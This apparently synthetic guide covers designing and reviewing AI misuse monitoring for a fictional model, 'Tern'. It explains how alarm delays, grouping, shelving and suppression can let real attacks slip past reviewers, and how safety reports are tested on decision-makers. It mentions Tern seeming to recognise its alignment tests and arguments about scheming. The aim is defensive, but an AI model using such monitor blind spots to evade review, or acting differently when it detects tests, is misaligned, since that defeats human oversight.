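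Tern's first monitor would need seven people on duty at all times to meet the plant targets. After the second check, one person would receive about five alarms an hour, under the plant's limit of 12. But that limit is too high for this work, because 12 reviews of five minutes each would fill the hour and leave no time to write up a case or take a break. Alarms also bunch together. If a third of the day's 116 alarms arrived within two hours, one reviewer would have 97 minutes of work each hour.

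### Remedies for overload

The quickest way to reduce alarms is usually to find the few sources that cause most of them. In an example from exida's *Alarm Management Services*, the ten most frequent alarms made up 69.8% of a plant's total, against a target of at most 5%. In the hospital study, one patient produced 45% of the 12,671 alarms that the nurse scientists checked, because the heartbeat signal was too weak in some of the monitor's leads. For Tern, the equivalent might be one customer whose crime-writing app sets off hundreds of alarms a day.

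The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2022) classes alarms as nuisances if they require no action, are triggered by normal operation, or "chatter", meaning they repeat rapidly. Rationalisation should already have removed the alarms that require no action. Engineers can deal with the rest in several ways, but each can hide a real problem.

With a **delay**, a system raises an alarm only if the problem lasts for a set time. In the hospital's cardiac unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The change counts as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would have removed nearly all of those, but the other warnings would have come later. Tern's team could wait until a second message in the same session looks suspicious. That would be a bad choice for questions about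 making a toxin, because a single answer might do all the harm.

An alarm with a **deadband** starts at one value and stops only at a clearly lower one. Suppose the alarm on Tern's dashboard starts at 10 flagged sessions an hour, and the hourly counts are 10, 9, 11, 9, 10, 8 and 6. Without a deadband, the alarm starts three times. If it stops only when the count falls below 7, it starts once and lasts six hours. During those six hours, however, a new and unrelated attack would not set off another alarm. IChemE's definition of an alarm flood also has a deadband.

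A deadband doesn't help if the limit itself is wrong. One patient's heart rate in the hospital study averaged 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130, and the monitor raised 15,433 high heart rate alarms in six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised this patient's limit to 150, but staff would then get no warning if the heart rate rose to 145.

Alarms that probably share a cause can be grouped into a single item. Stallard describes a proposal from researchers who studied aircraft cockpits, in which each hospital alarm would depend on which others had recently sounded. Tern's team could group sessions that contain the same text. If a popular puzzle about breaking into a bank sets off 40 alarms, a reviewer can open three sessions and close the whole group. But if one of the 40 is a real attack, three sessions chosen at random would include it only 7.5% of the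 time. A safer rule would keep any session out of the group if it also triggers a different alarm.

**Suppression by state.** A system can suppress alarms that mean nothing in certain conditions, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that an operator has switched off, as long as it knows the true state of the equipment. It often relies on people for that information. The hospital's monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers that helps prevent false alarms, but it was active for only a third of those patients. For Tern, the team might suppress alarms from its own testers during an exercise. The exemption should end automatically when the exercise does, because otherwise later alarms from a tester's account would go unseen.

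**Shelving.** Shelving an alarm means silencing it for a limited time, perhaps while someone repairs a faulty sensor. Bråberg and colleagues describe a case in which staff turned off a patient's alarms after an operation and did not turn them back on. The patient developed breathing trouble that nobody noticed, and died. Every shelved alarm therefore needs a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, when it should turn back on automatically. Under a separate table of monthly targets from Emerson, fewer than 1% of alarms should be out of service on average. If Tern's team shelves an alarm for the crime-writing app, seven days might be long enough to fix the monitor.

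Before adopting any of these changes, the team can replay the past month's alarms and count how many real ones the change would have hidden or delayed. At 16 real alarms a day, a month has about 490. Even if the change hides none of them, the true share it would hide could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the rule of three. The replay also can't test the change on kinds of harm that didn't occur that month.

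The team should also check that a change has reached every part of the system. Sowan and colleagues found that one bedside monitor had kept its old settings and raised 130 alarms that the new settings would have prevented. A monitor that wrongly kept an alarm switched off would be much harder to find, because there would be no extra alarms to count.

### What the decision-maker needs to see

The chief executive doesn't need a list of the noisiest alarms, but does need to know whether monitoring still works well enough to justify the release. A short monthly report on Tern could contain these measures, with limits that the company agreed beforehand:

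| Measure | Past month | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful sessions that got the right response | 74 of 100 (true rate could be 64% to 82%) | At least 70 |
| Alarms that were real | 14% | At least 5% |
| Urgent alarms handled within 30 minutes | 86% | At least 90% |
| Time with more alarms than the team could review | 2% | At most 5% |
| Shelved alarms | 3, none past the expiry date | None past the expiry date |

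The first measure is the most important because it covers the whole chain, including the reviewers. In this example, the two automated checks passed 81 of the 100 planted sessions to reviewers, who recognised 74. At that rate, about 5 of the 20 harmful sessions a day would not get the right response. The estimate depends on how closely the planted sessions resemble real misuse. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which sessions are planted, or they may read them more carefully than the rest.

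The team can't easily replace planted sessions with a random sample of sessions that the monitor didn't flag. Only about four harmful sessions a day get past both checks, so a sample of 10,000 from one day's two million would have about a 2% chance of including even one. Finding none would be almost no evidence that the monitor works.

Reviewers responded to 86% of urgent alarms on time, which is below the agreed 90% and therefore a reason to act. The chief executive could pay for more reviewers, cap the number of users, or switch off the feature that causes most of the urgent alarms. Accepting a lower limit is also possible, but the report should then record who accepted it and why.

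The table omits the total number of alarms because a fall could mean that attacks have decreased, that the monitor has broken, or that someone has shelved too many alarms. The monitoring team still needs the total to plan its shifts. ISA advises reviewing the average alarm rate over time as a performance measure and asks engineers not to add another alarm for it.

An average detection rate can also hide poor detection for one group. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of such images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, but warn that if the test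 resembles real use, abuse of Black children could go undetected more often.

Tern's 74 out of 100 could similarly be made up of 40 out of 45 planted sessions in English (89%) and 34 out of 55 in other languages (62%). The average would then be above the 70% limit even though the result for other languages was below it, so the monthly report should print the worst group's result beside the average.

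## Testing whether readers understand the report

The people who drafted Tern's decision page know what every number on it means, so a misleading label can look clear to them. Before the chief executive relies on the page, they can test it in three stages: check it against its data, ask readers questions about it, and see whether readers make the right decision from it. The third stage is needed because readers who answer every question correctly may still choose badly.

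### Checking every figure

Someone who did not make the charts should compare each one with its labels, the table of results and the text that discusses it. They could cover the text, write down what the chart alone seems to show, and then look for the same claim in the text. For the "dishonesty rate" figure in the Mythos Preview card, the checker would have written "the new model is the most dishonest" and found the opposite claim in the text just below.

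An AI model can make the same comparison in minutes. The reader who noticed that figure uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and asked whether anything was wrong with the plots. It flagged that figure first and also flagged the "hallucination rate" figure. Anthropic could have run this check before publication.

One success doesn't show how reliable such checks are. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in one pass and tries to remove false flags in another. They reviewed all 316 of its flags on 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker had already flagged something serious in each of those papers, so a larger share of its flags may be false on a cleaner document. To measure what it missed, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found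 60% of them, and 62% of those in tables and figures.

Suppose the checker performs equally well on Tern's full report and raises 30 flags, of which 25 are real. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the five false ones take 50 minutes. But if the 25 real mistakes are 60% of all those in the report, the checker has missed about 17. A false flag does more damage when a hurried drafter changes a correct number, so nobody should change a figure without checking the data. The team should also record why it dismissed each false flag, because the model may well raise it again on the next draft.

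The reader of the Mythos Preview card suggested asking the model to rank its flags and then checking only the top three. This would be faster, but it relies on the model to rank the flags accurately by importance. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, people judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be potentially substantive, and the checker had marked only 62 of those 86 that way. Checking every flag is worth a few hours when a release depends on the document.

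*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested newer systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers without planted errors. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, except for two open-weight systems. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the most advanced systems. The study also shows why a team should count false flags as well as calculate their share. On the machine learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but their share rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69.

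The instructions given to a model also affect how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two open-weight models 55 papers containing 145 planted errors, including descriptions that contradicted a figure. The models found 12% of the errors in an ordinary review and 22% when told to cross-check claims against tables and figures. Supplying the figures made them slightly worse, and neither model reliably caught errors that only the image could reveal. Both models are far weaker than today's best, but it is still sensible to ask for a specific comparison and to supply the numbers behind each chart along with the picture.

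Omissions are harder to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 planted errors. All the systems had trouble finding omissions, and every system missed the same seven errors. This is a serious gap for a safety report because the missing item may be a test that nobody ran, such as Tern's test in spoken conversation. A person should therefore compare the report with the list of tests the team had planned.

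Human checkers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors. Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes. Pairing one person with one model is probably better than using two models.

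In its 2012 *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises checkers who find several wrong labels in a control room to suspect the rest. Similarly, two wrong captions in a system card would be reason enough to recheck all its other captions.

### What a decision-maker has to understand

The most detailed proposal on comprehension comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They argue that a good safety case no longer shows that its writers understood the system, because AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has understood and deadlines leave less time for scrutiny.

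Under their method, the decision-maker has to understand four things. For Tern, these would be the argument that the release is safe, the system in its setting (the model, its safeguards and the 12 security firms), the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. Understanding the first three may not be enough without the fourth. For example, a chief executive might know everything about releasing Tern to 12 firms but never have asked whether the firms could do the same work with an older, safer model.

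The decision-maker shows understanding of each through five abilities:

- **Reason:** trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
- **Explain:** give the argument in their own words, including to someone who questions it.
- **Predict:** say what would happen to the conclusion if a fact changed.
- **Challenge:** find weaknesses in the argument.
- **Revise:** say how the argument would have to change after new evidence, and whether that is feasible.

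Barrett and colleagues wrote sample tests for prediction, challenge and explanation. To test whether the decision-maker can predict the effects of a change, an expert secretly prepares changes, such as halving the number of people who review the AI's work. The decision-maker writes down the consequences before seeing the expert's answer. To test whether the decision-maker can challenge an analysis, the expert plants mistakes in it. An explanation passes if the listener can restate the argument afterwards without help.

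No executive can reconstruct every part of a technical argument, so the method lets them rely on other people's understanding if they say why that is justified. They also record what they don't understand, noting how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. If an executive doesn't know how a model works internally but needs only its test results, the gap is harmless. If the decision does depend on something the executive doesn't understand, they have to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

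A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks by playing the roles of expert and decision-maker. In their main scenario, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team started from Google DeepMind's published argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. That argument covered use inside Google, and the team read it as covering only harms above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. After finding flaws they couldn't repair, they narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls for it.

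The other scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call on governments to sign a treaty against building superintelligent AI. The team only sketched how the method would apply to it. They concluded that the book argues much more fully that superintelligent AI is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments should sign one now.

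The trial showed that people can write these documents and that writing them exposes gaps. One team member recorded no understanding of where the top-level claim's probability of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the comprehension tests. Nobody yet knows whether the tests are practical, or whether they can distinguish an executive who understands the argument from one who has memorised the summary. Some are also unfinished, since the safety argument has no test for revision and in several other tests the decision-makers mark their own answers.

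They suspect that prediction will be especially important. This seems right, because a reader can repeat a sentence from the report without knowing what it implies. They leave open how much a chief executive should have to understand when relying on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

### Six questions about Tern

Testing four subjects with five abilities each would take far longer than reading the decision page. A shorter version could use one question for each ability and one for the record of what the reader doesn't understand:

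| Ability | Question | A good answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why would only vetted security firms get Tern? | It broke fully into a simulated network in 3 of 20 attempts, and the team had agreed that one would be enough to limit the release |
| Explain | What does "medium risk" mean here, in your own words? | About a 1 in 300 chance of over $10 million in damage within a year, if only the vetted firms have access |
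| Predict | Suppose Tern had scored 50% on the virus questions instead of 61%. What would change? | A lower score is better, and 50% is under the limit of 55%, so this result would no longer delay the release. The other conditions would remain |
| Challenge | A colleague says Tern's good alignment results make up for the deleted log. What is wrong with that? | Tern appears to recognise 22% of those tests, so it may behave differently in real use |
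| Revise | Testers discover that they had given Tern a password by mistake in all 20 break-in attempts. Which parts of the page are now unreliable? | The 3 in 20 and the estimates of break-in risk. The virus score and the 6-hour way around the safeguards still stand |
| Not understood | Which part could you not defend yourself, whom are you relying on, and would your decision change if they were wrong? | Something specific, such as the experts' estimate of 1 in 300 |

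Readers should be able to look at the page while they answer, as they would when making the decision. Someone other than the drafters should ask the questions and mark the answers against a key written in advance, because a drafter will be tempted to help or to accept a vague reply.

A few readers are enough to find the commonest problems. If 30% of people would misread a label, the chance that at least one of five readers does so is 83%:

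1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If 10% of readers would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of five test readers makes it is only 41%, so five good sets of answers don't prove that the page is clear. If two readers make the same mistake, the drafters should rewrite the page instead of explaining it to them, and then test the new version on different people.

A chief executive may refuse to take a comprehension test. The drafters can instead test the page by asking other people the first five questions, and ask the chief executive only the last one. The board could use a written answer to that question to see how much of the approval depends on someone else's judgement.

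### Experiments with the format of AI reports

No published experiment appears to have given decision-makers the same safety results in different formats and measured which format led to better release decisions, though a few studies have done something similar.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a one-page card with a full report on the risks and benefits of an AI system. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each wrote two emails supporting or opposing a system, one after reading a card and one after reading a report. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in a car park. Two of the researchers rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which format its writer had read.

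| Group | Email rating: report | Email rating: card | Time: report | Time: card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card did better in every group. The gain in rating was large, about the size of the typical spread between people. But a high rating meant that the email made a clear recommendation and gave specific arguments about risks, benefits, data and remedies. The card sets out much of this under headings, so it may have helped people cover the points raters looked for. Neither system had a correct verdict, and the study did not count whether people approved or rejected a system as a measure of success. The card was also shorter than the report, not just laid out differently. Some participants found it too simple for a complex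 decision, and 42% of the developers and 42% of the compliance experts preferred the report.

In the first experiment in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023), 1,326 people repeatedly chose which of two fictional AI models should invest their money or a client's. One model gave men and women the same return. The other favoured one gender but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw them in a bar chart. Changing the colour or direction of the bars made little difference.

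A later experiment added a label saying that a model was biased. People were less likely to choose the labelled model, even when it was the fairer of the two. If a report prints a risk level beside the evidence, readers may likewise follow a wrong label despite having the correct figures in front of them. However, choosing between two investments is much simpler than making a release decision, and it involved a trade-off between profit and fairness on which reasonable people differ.

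The experiment with the unfair bar exam model also measured decisions, but it varied both the format and the amount of information people received. A field study, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), added detailed documentation to 42 popular models that had little or none and compared their downloads with those of similar models. The results differed between its two batches, and downloads don't show whether anyone chose a suitable model.

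Other studies mostly describe how people use a format. Participants in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) understood a model's behaviour better when they could explore it with their own data. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), people using an interactive ranking of models found that broad categories often included tasks irrelevant to them, and some gave less weight to results from small samples. Reuel and colleagues have yet to run systematic usability tests of their online system.

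### Testing the decision itself

Tern's developer could run the missing experiment. One group of readers would get the 40 results in the order the testers wrote them up, and another would get the layered report with the decision page in front. Both versions have to contain the same facts, including the agreed limits and the dissent, so that the experiment compares formats rather than information. The limits also determine the correct answer, which is to release Tern only to vetted firms and only after the conditions are met.

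Readers could decide correctly on Tern merely because the format frightened them. The experiment therefore also needs a fictional model, say Wren, that is safe to release to everyone. Suppose that with the old format, 50% of readers decide correctly on Tern and 90% on Wren, and that with the new format, 90% do on Tern and 50% on Wren. The new format has made readers more cautious but no better at telling the two models apart.

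The number of readers depends on how large an improvement the developer wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 93 people:

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.2² ≈ 93

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people per group. Asking each reader to judge several fictional models reduces these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of models, because a careful reader will tend to get all of them right. With four models per reader and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, about 45 readers per group could replace the 93.

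Even 90 executives who approve AI releases would be very hard to find, so most of the readers have to be stand-ins. Managers who approve other risky projects, such as drug trials or plant start-ups, would be suitable, as would retired board members and regulators' staff, because they are used to deciding from evidence that other people have prepared. The developer's own testers would be poor stand-ins because they know too much about the tests. Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit and are probably good enough to show which of two labels more people misread.

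Bogucka and colleagues' results offer some support for using stand-ins to compare formats. The public wrote weaker emails than the experts, but the card raised ratings by 1.0 to 1.4 points in all three groups. The framing and chart experiments also offer some support, since radiologists and PhD students were susceptible too. Stand-ins are less useful for estimating how often a real chief executive would decide correctly. For that, the company could give its own executives the Tern and Wren reports as a rehearsal, although a test with so few people is much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out.

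### How nuclear plants test a control room

Nuclear plants also have few suitable people to test a design on, but they still test it. Under the NRC guidance, a company validates a new control room by having operators work through normal operation, faults and accidents in a simulator. The simulator has to closely reproduce the real displays, including delays in the data, as well as the room's lighting and noise. The company fixes problems found in earlier checks before it starts the validation.

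The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design, though they can work for the same company. The participants should be licensed operators with a realistic range of age and experience, not engineers or trainers. The guidance excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in an earlier evaluation, and crews picked because they perform well. The company balances the scenarios so that each crew gets a similar mix in a varied order, because assigning them at random works only with many crews. One utility validated a new digital control system with a team of just two supervisors and two reactor operators.

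For each scenario, the company decides beforehand what to measure and what counts as acceptable. Some measures determine whether the design passes, and others help explain why people struggled. The measures cover the state of the plant, the operators' actions, their workload and whether they understood what was happening. The company runs a pilot with different participants before the main test. After the test, people who did not do the original analysis check it, and the company has to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted.

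Most of this would also work for the dashboard for Tern's monitoring team, who are available to take part and have to respond within minutes. In a copy of the dashboard, the test team could cut off one firm's data, or leave the network filter switched on but not working. To pass, the duty officer might have to notice each fault within 15 minutes and take the agreed action. The dashboard's designers would not take part.

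A rehearsal is harder to make realistic for the decision page. The NRC asks companies to document the limits of their tests, such as the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety. A fictional release has the same weakness, because nobody loses money by delaying Wren or Tern. The test team can add a launch date, a rival's announcement and an estimate of lost sales to both versions of the report, but executives who own shares in the company will still know that the pressure isn't real.
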